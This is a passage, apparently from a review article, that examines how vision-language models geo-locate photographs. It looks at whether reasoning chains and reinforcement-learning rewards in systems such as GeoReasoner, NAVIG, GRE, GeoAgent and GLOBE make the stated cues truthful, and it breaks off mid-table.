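They also measured consistency, which is how often different wordings lead to nearly the same place. For one photograph and $V$ wordings with predicted points $p_1,\dots,p_V$, it is the share of pairs that lie within a distance $T$ of each other:

$$C=\frac{2}{V(V-1)}\sum_{j<k}\mathbf{1}\left[d(p_j,p_k)\le T\right]$$

Five wordings make ten pairs. If the model answers Prague for three wordings, Vienna for one and Munich for one, three pairs agree within 25 km and the consistency is 0.3. The formula does not use the true location, so a model that always answers "Prague" scores a perfect 1.

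For the strongest model, a version of GPT-4o, the long prompts raised consistency from 0.30 to 0.45 at 25 km and from 0.33 to 0.54 at 750 km. Waheed and colleagues attribute this to the more stable reasoning that long prompts elicit. But part of the gain seems to come from fewer replies without usable coordinates, which they count as infinitely far from the truth. With the short prompts, consistency hardly rose between 25 km (0.30) and 2,500 km (0.33). If the wordings had led to different guesses, many of those guesses should at least have been on the same continent, so consistency should have risen more.

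Waheed and colleagues' method of reading the replies could add to this, because it searches the text for numbers and ignores the letters N, S, E and W. Unless they converted such replies separately, a longitude of "74° W" would become 74° east. The long prompt contains sample coordinates, which can teach a model the expected format, and that would improve both measures without any better reasoning. LLaVA, one of the smaller models, sometimes copied the sample coordinates as its answer, and Waheed and colleagues removed those cases.

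Even with the long prompts, more than half of the pairs did not agree within 25 km. Someone who asks only once cannot tell whether a slightly different question would have produced a different location and explanation.

Newer models can write out long reasoning before they answer, and the user can often set how much. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning helps. They asked models which of four countries each of 500 GeoComp panoramas showed, with mostly neighbouring countries as the wrong options. Deeper reasoning did not consistently help, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost up to 2.5% at its high reasoning setting. They had removed easy pictures, such as those with national flags or scripts that only one country uses, so the remaining pictures probably had few distinguishing cues to reason about.

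Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models*, argue that giving every photograph the same depth of reasoning increases hallucinated cues and lowers accuracy. This is plausible, since a model that has to discuss road signs may invent them when the photograph shows only a meadow. *Recognition through Reasoning* (2025), which presents a model trained by reinforcement learning, also points out that cues such as vegetation and building style can narrow a photograph down to a region but rarely separate two towns 20 km apart.

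### GeoReasoner and the locatability score

Prompting can only draw on what a model already knows. Li and colleagues trained GeoReasoner on clues from GeoGuessr and Tuxun so that it would also learn what players of these games know. Each clue comes with a street view that illustrates it. For example, one clue is that houses in central Chile are more likely to have terracotta roofs. The clues mostly identify countries, so Li and colleagues needed other pictures to teach the model about cities.

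They collected more than 130,000 Google Street View images from 72 cities in 48 countries. Many of these showed tunnels, walls or anonymous greenery, so they devised a score to pick out the useful ones. A segmentation model first measures what share of the picture each class of object covers. A language model then compares the name of each class, such as "building", with the text of every clue. Li and colleagues set weak similarities to zero, average the rest over all the clues and rescale the result, which gives each class a weight. The locatability of an image is the sum of the shares multiplied by the weights:

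$$\text{locatability}=\sum_{k=1}^{n} I_k\,w_k$$

Here $I_k$ is the share of the picture that class $k$ covers and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose, with invented weights, that signs have a weight of 1, roads 0.6, buildings 0.5, vegetation 0.2 and sky 0.1. A city street with 40% road, 40% plain buildings and 20% sky scores 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.46. A country road with 20% road, 50% vegetation, 29% sky and 1% signs scores 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.029 + 0.01, about 0.26. Li and colleagues kept images that scored above 0.4, so they would keep the street and discard the country road.

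That could be the wrong choice, because the formula counts a sign's area and ignores its text. The sign on the country road adds only 0.01 to the score, though it might name a Czech village. The plain buildings add 0.20, even if they could stand in any of thirty countries.

The score still works for choosing training data in bulk. Li and colleagues trained models on sets of 10,000 images and tested them on 1,000 randomly chosen ones. The model trained only on low-scoring images got 63% of countries and 47% of cities right, compared with 72% and 51% for the model trained only on high-scoring images. The 0.4 threshold left more than 70,000 images for training the full model.

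Yu and colleagues call the score static and superficial, because it cannot separate a photograph with no information about its location from one that needs several steps of inference. Their replacement multiplies the old score $L$ by a factor based on how two existing systems did on the same photograph:

$$L_{\text{opt}}=L\left[(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,e^{-\gamma_1 d_1}\,e^{-\gamma_2\max(0,\,d_1-d_2)}\right]$$

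Here $d_1$ is the error of a VLM that reasons, $d_2$ is the error of a system that also looks up similar photographs, and $\alpha$, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. The new score doesn't separate the two kinds of photograph either. If the VLM misses by 3,000 km, the score is low whether or not the other system found the place, and even lower if the other system did. To pick out the photographs that need longer reasoning, Yu and colleagues need a second label that records whether the other system was closer by some margin. Computing either error requires the true location, so the score can be used to sort training images but can't be computed for a photograph of unknown origin.

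### Two stages of training

GeoReasoner starts from Qwen-VL, an open VLM built on the language model Qwen-7B. Adjusting all of its billions of parameters would be expensive, so Li and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each chosen weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the correction has 65,536 numbers to learn, or 0.4% as many.

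Li and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on the clues and then a second on top of it. In the first, reasoning stage, the model receives a street view and is asked which country it shows and why. The target answer gives the country and then a reason, for example "South Korea" followed by "Korean signboard". The second stage uses the 70,000 filtered images to train the model to name cities as well as countries, without giving reasons.

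| Training | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen-VL) | 58.29% | 37.43% |
| Reasoning stage only | 69.71% | 41.14% |
| Location stage only | 78.03% | 70.29% |
| Both stages | 82.37% | 75.21% |

Adding the reasoning stage to the location stage raised country accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and city accuracy by 4.9. Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning stage is necessary and helps the model capture relations between image features, clues and places.

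The percentages count only usable answers. Li and colleagues call the share of usable answers "recall". It is at least 99% for every version of GeoReasoner, so it hardly affects this comparison, although untrained Qwen-VL gave a usable city for only 89% of the pictures. Recall matters far more for GPT-4V, which answered only a third of the questions. It mostly replied that it was sorry but could not help, or that it was unable to determine locations from image content. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy. The questions it answered may have been the easier ones, and if refusals count as errors, its accuracy drops from 89% to about 30%. Neither figure shows how well it could have located all the photographs, and its refusals give the user no reasons to check.

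The gain from the reasoning stage may come from extra training data rather than from the reasons, because that stage also shows the model about 3,000 more street views labelled with their countries. Players chose these pictures because they illustrate something distinctive, so they could improve the model more than 3,000 ordinary ones would. Li and colleagues don't report either of two tests that could show what the reasons contribute. One would train a third version on the same pictures and countries without the reasons, and the other would train a fourth version with the reasons shuffled among the pictures. If all the versions trained on these pictures scored about 82% on countries, the extra labels would explain the improvement.

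The answer format is another ground for doubt. In the reasoning stage, the country comes before the reason, and the prompt that Li and colleagues used to compare models also puts the reasons after the country and city. That prompt tells the model to think step by step, but if the model keeps to the format, it writes the location first. Training on reasons could still have changed the weights in a way that improves the predicted location, but the reason a user reads was written after the location and so could not have affected it.

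Li and colleagues present three street views as evidence that GeoReasoner gives good reasons. In one, the model connects the word "COMFORT" on a taxi with a Singapore taxi company, a cue that is visible in the image and helps distinguish the location from others. In another, a large "NEW YORK" sign misled LLaVA, but GeoReasoner recognised the Las Vegas Strip. Three chosen examples cannot show how often the model names cues that are absent from the image.

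Two annotators in Song and colleagues' study examined 1,500 explanations from GeoReasoner, GPT-4o and GeoCoT, and found 237 invented objects in GeoReasoner's, 43 in GPT-4o's and 5 in GeoCoT's. GeoReasoner named the right country for only 9.2% of the GeoComp photographs and placed 26% of those in Im2GPS3k within 750 km. Li and colleagues had reported 83% on Im2GPS3k, after removing photographs with low locatability and training the model further on 10,000 Flickr images. These differences explain some of the gap, but Song and colleagues' Im2GPS3k results for GeoReasoner are identical to their results for untrained Qwen-VL at all three distances. Perhaps GeoReasoner's training did not take proper effect in Song and colleagues' set-up, in which case the 237 invented objects would be weak evidence about the model that Li and colleagues tested.

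Li and colleagues report that GeoReasoner, like GPT-4V, placed replicas of the Eiffel Tower in Paris. They attribute GeoReasoner's mistake to the importance it has learned to give to architectural style. The clues may encourage this, since a player's clue typically links one feature to one place. A list of such clues links this kind of tower to Paris but doesn't describe what the surrounding streets should look like if the tower is a copy.

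### A guidebook inside a classifier

Two years before GeoReasoner, Luo, Biamby and colleagues (2022) ran the kind of control in *G^3* that Li and colleagues lack. They built a classifier for 90 countries using 3,832 sentences from a single-author GeoGuessr guidebook, each of which names at least one place. For each photograph, their model, G3, gives every sentence a weight, and the sentences with the highest weights serve as a kind of explanation, though the model writes no reasons itself.

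CLIP's image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding $x$, and one trained layer turns $x$ into a score $a_i$ for each sentence. A text encoder has already converted the sentences into embeddings $G_i$. G3 averages these, using the scores as weights:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(a_i)\,G_i$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A final layer predicts the country from $\hat G$ and the output of an image-only network. In some versions, Luo and colleagues also fed CLIP's embedding directly into this layer.

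Training can include a hint about which guidebook sentences deserve weight. A sentence counts as relevant to a photograph if it mentions the country where the photograph was taken. On average, 76 sentences qualify, or 2% of the guidebook. The model gets no such hint at test time.

The control replaced the guidebook with an equal number of sentences from news articles, so it had the same extra parameters but no geographic advice. The table gives the share of 3,600 test images placed in the right country, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

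| Text supplied | Image-only network | Same, with CLIP's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% ± 1.5 | 64.5% ± 3.0 |
| News sentences | 65.6% ± 2.7 | 60.4% ± 3.5 |
| Guidebook | 67.3% ± 1.1 | 63.6% ± 3.7 |
| Guidebook, with training hints | 69.7% ± 0.6 | 70.3% ± 0.2 |

In the first column, the guidebook added about 2 points and news sentences added almost nothing, which suggests that the content of the text helps a little. In the second column, the guidebook without hints did slightly worse than no text. Only the hints brought a clear improvement, about 4 to 6 points over the model with no text.

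The hints are country labels in another form. They train the scoring layer to recognise, say, Ghana, and to raise the scores of all sentences that mention it. The model might have improved as much if Luo and colleagues had divided the news sentences arbitrarily among the 90 countries and trained it with the same kind of hint. They did not run this test, so the guidebook's advice could account for anything from very little to most of the improvement.

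The hints also make the sentences weaker explanations. A sentence about yellow licence plates in Ghana counts as relevant to every Ghanaian photograph, even one with no cars, so training does not reward the model for choosing cues that are visible in the photograph. G3 correctly placed a photograph of a desert road in Botswana, while the two versions without text chose Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Its top ten sentences included one about Botswana's mix of desert and savanna, which fits the picture, but the sentence with the highest weight was about the skyscrapers of Dubai.

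The top ten sentences that a user reads also account for very little of what reaches the final layer. In Luo and colleagues' formula, ReLU turns negative scores into 0 and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, so every sentence has a weight between 0.5 and 1. If the top ten all had a weight of 1 and the other 3,822 had the minimum of 0.5, the top ten would make up about 0.5% of the total weight, which is the most they can contribute.

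### Learning from players' commentary

Guidebooks give general rules, whereas a player who talks through a round explains a guess about one picture. In *NAVIG*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected such commentary from the videos of five GeoGuessr players. They started with 2,637 rounds and removed those with short transcripts, tight time limits or poor guesses. The remaining 1,120 rounds form the NaviClues dataset.

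Spoken commentary is untidy, so GPT-4o was used to rewrite it as continuous reasoning. It received the picture, the transcript and the correct location, with an instruction to begin "without revealing that you know the exact location". The result therefore reads like a deduction even though GPT-4o had the correct location from the start. Some of the cues came from a player, but GPT-4o may have picked others from the picture to fit the answer, and the text does not distinguish them. In the example for Ashkelon in Israel, the reasoning cites palm trees, flat roofs and neatly paved roads, which may all be in the picture but would suit much of the Mediterranean coast.

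NAVIG, the system that Zhang and colleagues trained on this data, has three parts. The Reasoner is a VLM fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA to write reasoning in the style of NaviClues. The Searcher crops signs and houses from the photograph and looks them up in guidebooks or on a map, or asks a VLM about them. The Guesser, another VLM, predicts the coordinates from the photograph and all this text. Because a separate step writes the reasons before the Guesser answers, Zhang and colleagues can remove them and observe what changes.

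They built NAVIG on three open VLMs and tested it on 5,000 street views. The table shows the share within 750 km.

| VLM | By itself | NAVIG without training on NaviClues | NAVIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V | 15.9% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| LLaVA | 23.1% | 13.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 66.7% | 60.9% | 66.9% |

(Zhang and colleagues' ablation implies 29.2% for MiniCPM-V by itself, which conflicts with the 15.9% in their main results.)

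For LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, the untrained system did worse than the VLM alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning from an untrained model can mislead the final guess. Training on NaviClues raised the system's performance above that of the VLM alone for LLaVA, and to about the same level for Qwen2-VL, the strongest of the three VLMs.

At this distance, trained reasoning added 0.3 points to what Qwen2-VL could already do, or about 15 photographs out of 5,000. Qwen2-VL reached 66.7% by itself, and the system reached 67.0% with the Reasoner and no Searcher. Removing the Reasoner from the full Qwen2-VL version lowered the result by 4.0 points, to 62.9%. That is below what Qwen2-VL reached by itself, so the Searcher's text must have been leading the Guesser away from correct answers. The full system was better at avoiding very large errors, and cut the average error from 1,124 km to 965 km.

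The Searcher could rarely help, since it retrieved guidebook text for only 128 of the 5,000 street views and map results for only 70. Most of its contributions were more VLM-generated text about houses.

Unlike GeoReasoner's reasons, the Reasoner's text clearly affects the final answer, since accuracy changes when it is missing. But the cues in the text may have no effect, because the text also always names a country, correctly for 79.6% of the street views, and the Guesser could simply be copying that name. Zhang and colleagues could check this by deleting only the place names or only the cues from the text.

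One of NAVIG's failures shows how a written reason can still help a reader. NAVIG predicted Berlin for a picture of a shopping centre in Ivangorod, Russia, 1,191 km away. The reasoning cites a shop called "KLICK" and treats the name as German. The sign is in the picture, so the cue is grounded, but a reader who knows that shops all over Europe use German and English names would immediately see that it is weak evidence.

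## Rewarding reasoning during reinforcement learning

GeoReasoner and NAVIG's Reasoner were trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. The training loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to each word fragment of the example. If the example ends in "Plzeň", the loss is the same whether the model assigns the remaining probability to nearby Prague or to Perth, Australia. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program gives each complete answer a score, called the reward. The reward can reflect anything the program can compute, such as the distance between the predicted and true locations or whether the objects named in the text appear in the photograph.

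Since 2025, several groups have trained VLMs for geo-localization with reinforcement learning, and they generally describe their models as more interpretable and more accurate. The reward can directly improve the stated reasons only if it depends on what those reasons claim, and in several of these systems it doesn't.

### Four answers to one photograph

These groups all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from earlier work on mathematical reasoning. For each photograph, the model writes $k$ answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A program gives answer $j$ a reward $r_j$, and the answer's advantage is the amount by which it beats the group's average:

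$$A_j=r_j-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}r_l$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

The distance reward that Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization*, used to train a model called Geo-R can serve as an example. For an error of $d$ kilometres, it is

$$r=\begin{cases}1-0.5\,\dfrac{d}{750} & d\le 750\\[2mm] 0.5-0.3\,\dfrac{d-750}{1750} & 750<d\le 2500\\[2mm] 0.2-0.2\,\dfrac{d-2500}{17500} & d>2500\end{cases}$$

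Suppose that a model writes four answers for the photograph of the Czech road. The average reward is 0.85.

| Predicted location | Stated reason | Error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Czechia | A Czech bollard, which is in the photograph | 15 km | 0.99 | +0.14 |
| Western Czechia | A Czech road sign, which is not in the photograph | 15 km | 0.99 | +0.14 |
| Bavaria | The same bollard, misread as German | 60 km | 0.96 | +0.11 |
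| Southern Sweden | Spruces, which are in the photograph | 983 km | 0.46 | −0.39 |

GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, so this update encourages the invented road sign as much as the real bollard. It also encourages the misread bollard. It discourages only the Swedish answer, although the photo does contain spruces.

Two of the systems described below instead give no reward when the predicted country is wrong. If such a reward were 1 for both Czech answers and 0 for the other two, the advantages would be +0.5 for the first pair and −0.5 for the second. Training would then discourage misreading the bollard but still encourage inventing the sign.

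The model's parameters do not move by the full advantage. GRPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of a word fragment under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. With $\epsilon=0.2$, making a fragment of a good answer more than 20% more probable brings no further gain. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting.

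If all the answers to a photograph earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that photograph. Wu and colleagues noticed this late in training, when many photographs showed city centres and landmarks that the model already located well. They therefore took 100,000 photographs that a small VLM placed correctly and kept 200,000 harder photographs taken more than 200 km from any of them.

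Some versions of GRPO, including the one used in *GeoAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, this changes the Swedish answer's advantage from −0.39 to −1.73. If three answers had been 15 km off and the fourth had been the Bavarian one, which was only 60 km off, the Bavarian answer would also have received −1.73.

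A distance reward could still improve a model's stated reasons indirectly. If the model relies on its own text, an invented cue should often lead it to the wrong place, so training over many photographs would discourage inventing cues. This only works if predictions are worse when cues are invented. A model that recognises western Czechia from the general look of the landscape, and then invents a road sign to match, will invent signs mostly when its prediction is right, so the reward would not discourage them.

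### Five systems and their benchmark results

*Recognition through Reasoning* presents a model called GLOBE. In *GRE Suite*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model called GRE. Yu and colleagues, who proposed the revised locatability score, call their model Geo-ADAPT.

| Model | Source of the reasoning text | Reward for the location | Reward for the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBE | Chains from two large VLMs, filtered automatically | Right country and city | Share of named objects that match the photograph or a reference chain |
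| GRE | Chains from OpenAI's o3, corrected by annotators | Distance | Correct format |
| Geo-R | Place names looked up from the true coordinates | Distance | Correct format |
| GeoAgent | Chains from geography experts and players | Distance and similarity of the address | Whether the answer follows from the chain |
| Geo-ADAPT | Generated chains, some with cues from similar photographs | Right country and city, distance | Suitable length, and match of named objects with the photograph and a reference chain |

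Every model except Geo-ADAPT started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM. The next table shows the share of Im2GPS3k photographs that each model placed within 750 km of the true location, along with each group's own figure for the VLM before its training.

| Model | Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBE | 59.0% | 71.5% | 12.5 |
| GRE | 42.1% | 69.3% | 27.2 |
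| Geo-R | 61.4% | 75.3% | 13.9 |
| GeoAgent | 43.1% | 76.2% | 33.1 |

The four figures for the same untrained VLM on the same benchmark differ by up to 19 points. This could be due to different prompts or different ways of handling unusable replies or turning place names into coordinates. The size of a gain therefore depends as much on the starting figure as on the training. Geo-ADAPT reached 77.9%, but it started from a newer VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B.

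Coordinate-only models do about as well as some of these systems. *Recognition through Reasoning* reports 69.7% for GeoCLIP and 72.4% for PIGEOTTO, another coordinate-only model, which puts PIGEOTTO slightly above GLOBE. Both coordinate-only models were trained on millions of photographs, while GLOBE was trained on 33,000 in addition to any in Qwen's earlier training data. When Wang and colleagues limited GeoCLIP to 5% of its usual training set, GRE beat it by 1.7 points on Im2GPS3k. On a set of street views spread evenly around the world, GRE beat the fully trained GeoCLIP by 9.1 points.

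### A chain of place names

Wu and colleagues object to reasoning chains generated by other models because they can contain hallucinations, redundancy and inconsistencies. Their alternative, Chain of Region, looks up the country, region and city at a photograph's true coordinates and trains the model to write these names before the coordinates. For the Czech road, the target text would amount to "Czechia, Plzeň Region, Plzeň" and a coordinate pair. Looking up the names avoids hallucinations, and it let them prepare 500,000 photographs without annotators.

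Geo-R's reasoning chain also provides no visual evidence. According to Wu and colleagues, the chain guides the model to judge from visible cues such as vegetation and architecture, but none of these cues appear in the target text. If Geo-R places the Czech road in Bavaria, the user reads only "Germany, Bavaria", with no cue such as a bollard to check, and could have learned the same by looking up the predicted coordinate on a map.

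The reward doesn't depend on the place names either. It is the distance reward multiplied by a format reward, which is 1 if the output contains exactly one coordinate pair in the required form and 0 otherwise. An answer that begins "Germany, Bavaria" and ends with the correct coordinates in the Czech Republic would get the full reward, although Wu and colleagues describe the format reward as reflecting the interpretability of the reasoning chain.

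Because the chain is simple, Wu and colleagues could train a small, 3-billion-parameter VLM with and without it. The table shows how many percentage points the place names added to accuracy on Im2GPS3k.

| Training | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 10,000 photographs | +1.5 | +2.5 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Supervised, 100,000 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
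| Supervised, 500,000 | +2.2 | +0.8 | +1.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Supervised 10,000, then GRPO on random photographs | −0.3 | −3.3 | +0.7 | −4.5 | −5.7 |
| Supervised 10,000, then GRPO on hard photographs | +0.8 | +0.1 | −7.0 | +2.1 | +4.7 |

The names almost always helped a little with supervised training, but with reinforcement learning they lowered accuracy at four of the five distances on random photographs and had mixed effects on hard ones. It is hard to see what in the method would cause a loss of 7 points at 200 km and a gain of 2 points at 750 km, so these changes may reflect variation between training runs.

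Prompting can provide much of the benefit without training. When Wu and colleagues prompted the untrained 7-billion-parameter VLM to name the country, region and city first, its accuracy at 750 km rose from 61.4% to 73.4%. All subsequent training raised this to 75.3%. Training improved precise predictions much more, raising the share within 1 km from 7.1% to 18.1%. But the same prompt lowered the accuracy of an untrained 32-billion-parameter VLM at 750 km from 68.4% to 66.7%.

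### What a teacher model passes on

Many developers have a stronger model write the example chains, a practice called distillation. Wang and colleagues used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to build a dataset called GRE30K. They asked it to discuss architecture, written text, vegetation, terrain and transport in each photograph and then give coordinates. They set aside answers too far from the true location, and three annotators corrected invented descriptions and inconsistent reasoning in the rest. This left 20,000 chains.

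One of their examples shows why the annotators were needed. For a photograph taken inside a community hall in Birmingham, o3 relied on a mug printed with the name of a local street, "QUINTON ROAD WEST". Its reasoning also cited a match with the temperate broadleaf biome and the gently rolling terrain, neither of which is visible from inside a hall. The corrected chain drops both claims. The distance filter could not have caught them, because the mug was enough to get the location right.

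Annotators also missed some mistakes. Another example in the dataset shows shop signs for handbag wholesalers in New York. The chain matches them to the wholesale district around Canal Street, but the recorded location is about 3 km further north. The signs are real and do indicate New York, so the chain passed a distance filter even though its last step is wrong.

GRE learned to imitate these chains and then went through two rounds of GRPO. In the first round, it was given a photograph and one of o3's chains, judged whether the answer was true, and received a reward of 1 if its judgment matched the label. Wang and colleagues intended this to teach the model to assess reasoning, but the label depends only on the distance between o3's coordinates and the recorded location. For an old photograph of a church in Ottawa, o3 proposed St Alban's in the Sandy Hill district, 2.4 km from the recorded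 location. The label is "True", so if the recorded location is right, GRE was rewarded for accepting the wrong church.

In the second round, GRE wrote its own chains and coordinates, and the reward was

$$r=\frac{2}{1+e^{d/\theta}}$$

where $d$ is the error and $\theta$ sets how quickly the reward falls. An exact answer earns 1 and an answer $\theta$ kilometres away earns 0.54. The chain only had to appear between the right tags.

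| Training of GRE | Within 25 km | Within 750 km | Within 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 42.1% | 53.0% |
| Imitation of o3's chains | 29.3% | 62.4% | 78.8% |
| Imitation, then judging | 28.1% | 63.3% | 78.6% |
| Imitation, then distance reward | 36.1% | 67.3% | 83.3% |
| All three | 35.3% | 69.3% | 85.7% |

The judging round had little effect by itself. Before the distance round, it raised accuracy by about 2 points at 750 and 2,500 km and lowered it by 0.8 points at 25 km. Imitating the reasoning chains brought the largest gain, but each of the 20,000 chains ended with coordinates, so the extra location data may explain part of that gain, as with GeoReasoner.

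Wang and colleagues also built GREval-Bench, a benchmark of 3,000 photographs for scoring both a model's reasoning and its predicted location. GPT-4o sorts each step of the model's reasoning chain into background information, image description or logical inference. The reasoning quality score averages the share of listed geographic indicators mentioned in the background information, a CLIP-based score of how well the descriptions match the photograph, and the similarity of the inferences to those in a reference chain.

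GRE scored 59.5 on reasoning, while the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which is over four times its size, scored 55.6. But o3 drafted the reference chains, and GRE had learned to write like o3, so part of its lead may come from matching o3's style. A model can also score well on reasoning and still predict locations poorly. Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.4 but placed only 9.4% of the photographs within 750 km, whereas InternVL3-8B, another open VLM, scored 36.5 and placed 25.9% within that distance.

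o3 had the true coordinates when it drafted the reference chains, so the chains began as post-hoc rationalizations. Annotators then reviewed them. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) likewise conditions its training chains on the true coordinate. *REVERSE* (2026), which trains a model to search for outside evidence, takes both the example searches and the labels for useful evidence from one teacher model, Kimi-K2.6.

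GLOBE uses two teacher models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B, and automatic checks instead of human annotators. Its dataset, MP16-Reason, includes a Flickr photograph only if the teachers located it correctly and agreed on both the place and the reasoning. A segmentation model is then used to check whether the objects named in the reasoning appear in the photograph. Requiring agreement removes mistakes that only one teacher makes, but if both have learned that English street scenes usually include a red postbox, both may mention one that isn't there. The segmentation model could catch that error if it has a class for postboxes, but it can't check the teachers' reading of a sign.

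### Human chains and a test of consistency

Jin and colleagues object that AI-written reasoning chains may depart from human reasoning and amplify the models' biases. For their GeoSeek dataset, they collected 10,000 chains from geography experts, experienced players and public material from the GeoGuessr and Tuxun communities. They used GPT-4o only to standardise the wording and format, but as with NaviClues, this rewriting could also change the reasoning.

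GeoAgent, which learned from human chains, and GRE, which learned from o3's, can be roughly compared because both started from the same VLM and were first trained by imitation. After that stage alone, GeoAgent placed 62.7% of Im2GPS3k photographs within 750 km and GRE placed 62.4%. Within 25 km, the figures were 32.8% for GeoAgent and 29.3% for GRE. GeoAgent made two passes over half as many chains as GRE, which made one pass. The human chains therefore brought no clear advantage in finding the right country. They could still have produced more truthful reasons, which these figures do not measure.

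GeoAgent's reward in the GRPO stage has three parts:

$$R=1.5\,e^{-d/\tau}+1.0\,R_{\text{sem}}+0.5\,R_{\text{con}}$$

The first part of the reward falls as the distance between the predicted and true locations grows, at a rate set by $\tau$. $R_{\text{sem}}$ compares the embeddings of the predicted and true addresses at each level, so that "Hefei" and "Hefei City" count as nearly the same answer. For $R_{\text{con}}$, a second model, the consistency agent, predicts the location from GeoAgent's reasoning chain. GeoAgent receives this part of the reward if the chain supports its answer.

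This catches a chain that discusses Germany and then concludes "Czechia", but it can also reward invented evidence. Suppose two answers both give the correct Czech address. One mentions only the spruces and fields in the image, which aren't enough for the agent to work out the location, and earns 2.5. The other includes an invented sign reading "Plzeň 12 km", which makes the location easy to find, and earns 3. Their average is 2.75, so GRPO discourages the first chain and encourages the second. A post-hoc rationalization would usually pass the same test, because its purpose is to support the answer.

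Jin and colleagues present a curve of reward values over training as evidence that the consistency reward is important. A rising curve shows that the model has learned to earn the reward, but not how. The GRPO stage raised accuracy at 750 km from 62.7% to 76.2%, but it introduced all three parts of the reward and 20,000 new street views together, so the gain can't be attributed to the consistency reward.

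On GeoSeek-Val, Jin and colleagues' own test set of 3,000 street views, GeoAgent placed 60.4% of the images within 750 km of their true locations, compared with 56.1% for GeoCLIP, 53.5% for GeoReasoner and 39.2% for GLOBE. GLOBE's developers, who trained it on Flickr photographs, had criticised models trained on street views for doing badly on other pictures. Apparently, models trained on other pictures can also do badly on street views.

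### Rewards that look at the picture

GLOBE's reward does look at what the chain claims. A program extracts the set $E$ of objects that the chain names and computes the share that match a second set, $V$:

$$R_{\text{vis}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\mathrm{Match}(e,V)$$

$V$ contains the objects that a segmentation model finds in the photograph and those that the reference chain names, so any object the teachers invented in that chain counts as visible. The reward also sets no minimum number of objects, so a chain that mentions only "building" for a photograph of a building gets the maximum score of 1.

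The grounding reward can also be the same whether or not the model reads text correctly, as a training example from MP16-Reason shows. The reasoning chain identifies the place as Columbus, Ohio, from a stadium scoreboard that reads "Ohio State" and "Michigan". The extracted objects are the stadium, the scoreboard and the seating. A model that misread the scoreboard as "Penn State" would name the same objects and get the same grounding reward, even though the lettering identifies the place.

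GLOBE's developers tested the rewards by leaving them out, using 12,000 photographs from MP16-Reason. The third reward in the table, for locatability, comes from a classifier that estimates whether a photograph can be located.

| Rewards used | Right city | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.2% | 78.3% |
| Location | 50.3% | 87.3% |
| Location and grounding | 50.5% | 87.2% |
| Location and locatability | 51.7% | 87.6% |
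| Location, grounding and locatability | 53.2% | 88.5% |
| Grounding | 48.8% | 83.7% |

The grounding reward added 1.5 points to city accuracy when the locatability reward was present and 0.2 points when it was absent. Adding the locatability reward to the location and grounding rewards raised city accuracy by 2.7 points, although its published formula implies that it should have no effect. The formula depends only on the photograph, so all answers to one photograph receive the same amount, which GRPO cancels when it subtracts the group's average. Either the code differs from the formula, or two training runs can differ by 2.7 points by chance, in which case the 1.5-point gain from grounding may also be due to chance.

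City accuracy rose by almost 12 points even when grounding was the only reward. This reward does not compare the predicted location with the true one, so some of the improvement in every row may come from more careful description or from practice with the answer format. All the models trained with GRPO wrote chains, so comparing them tests the rewards but not whether writing the chains helped.

GLOBE used GRPO without an imitation stage first. This doesn't always work. *GeoVista* (2025), which trains a model to search the web, reports that reinforcement learning alone left the model giving overly concise responses.

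For Geo-ADAPT, Yu and colleagues developed a stricter version of the grounding reward. A program extracts the set $E$ of entities that the model's chain names and the set $E^*$ that a reference chain names. An object detector called Grounding-DINO then searches the photograph $I$ for each entity $e$ in $E$ and returns its highest confidence, $G(e,I)$, between 0 and 1. The reward is the average confidence multiplied by the overlap between the two sets:

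$$R_{\text{vis}}=\left(\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}G(e,I)\right)\cdot\frac{|E\cap E^*|}{|E\cup E^*|}$$

Suppose the reference chain for the Czech road names a bollard, spruces, a field and a farmhouse. The detector's confidence is 0.6 for the bollard and 0.9 each for the spruces and the field. It is 0.8 for a chapel in the background and 0.2 for a road sign that isn't there.

| Entities in the model's chain | Average confidence | Overlap | Reward |
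|---|---|---|---|
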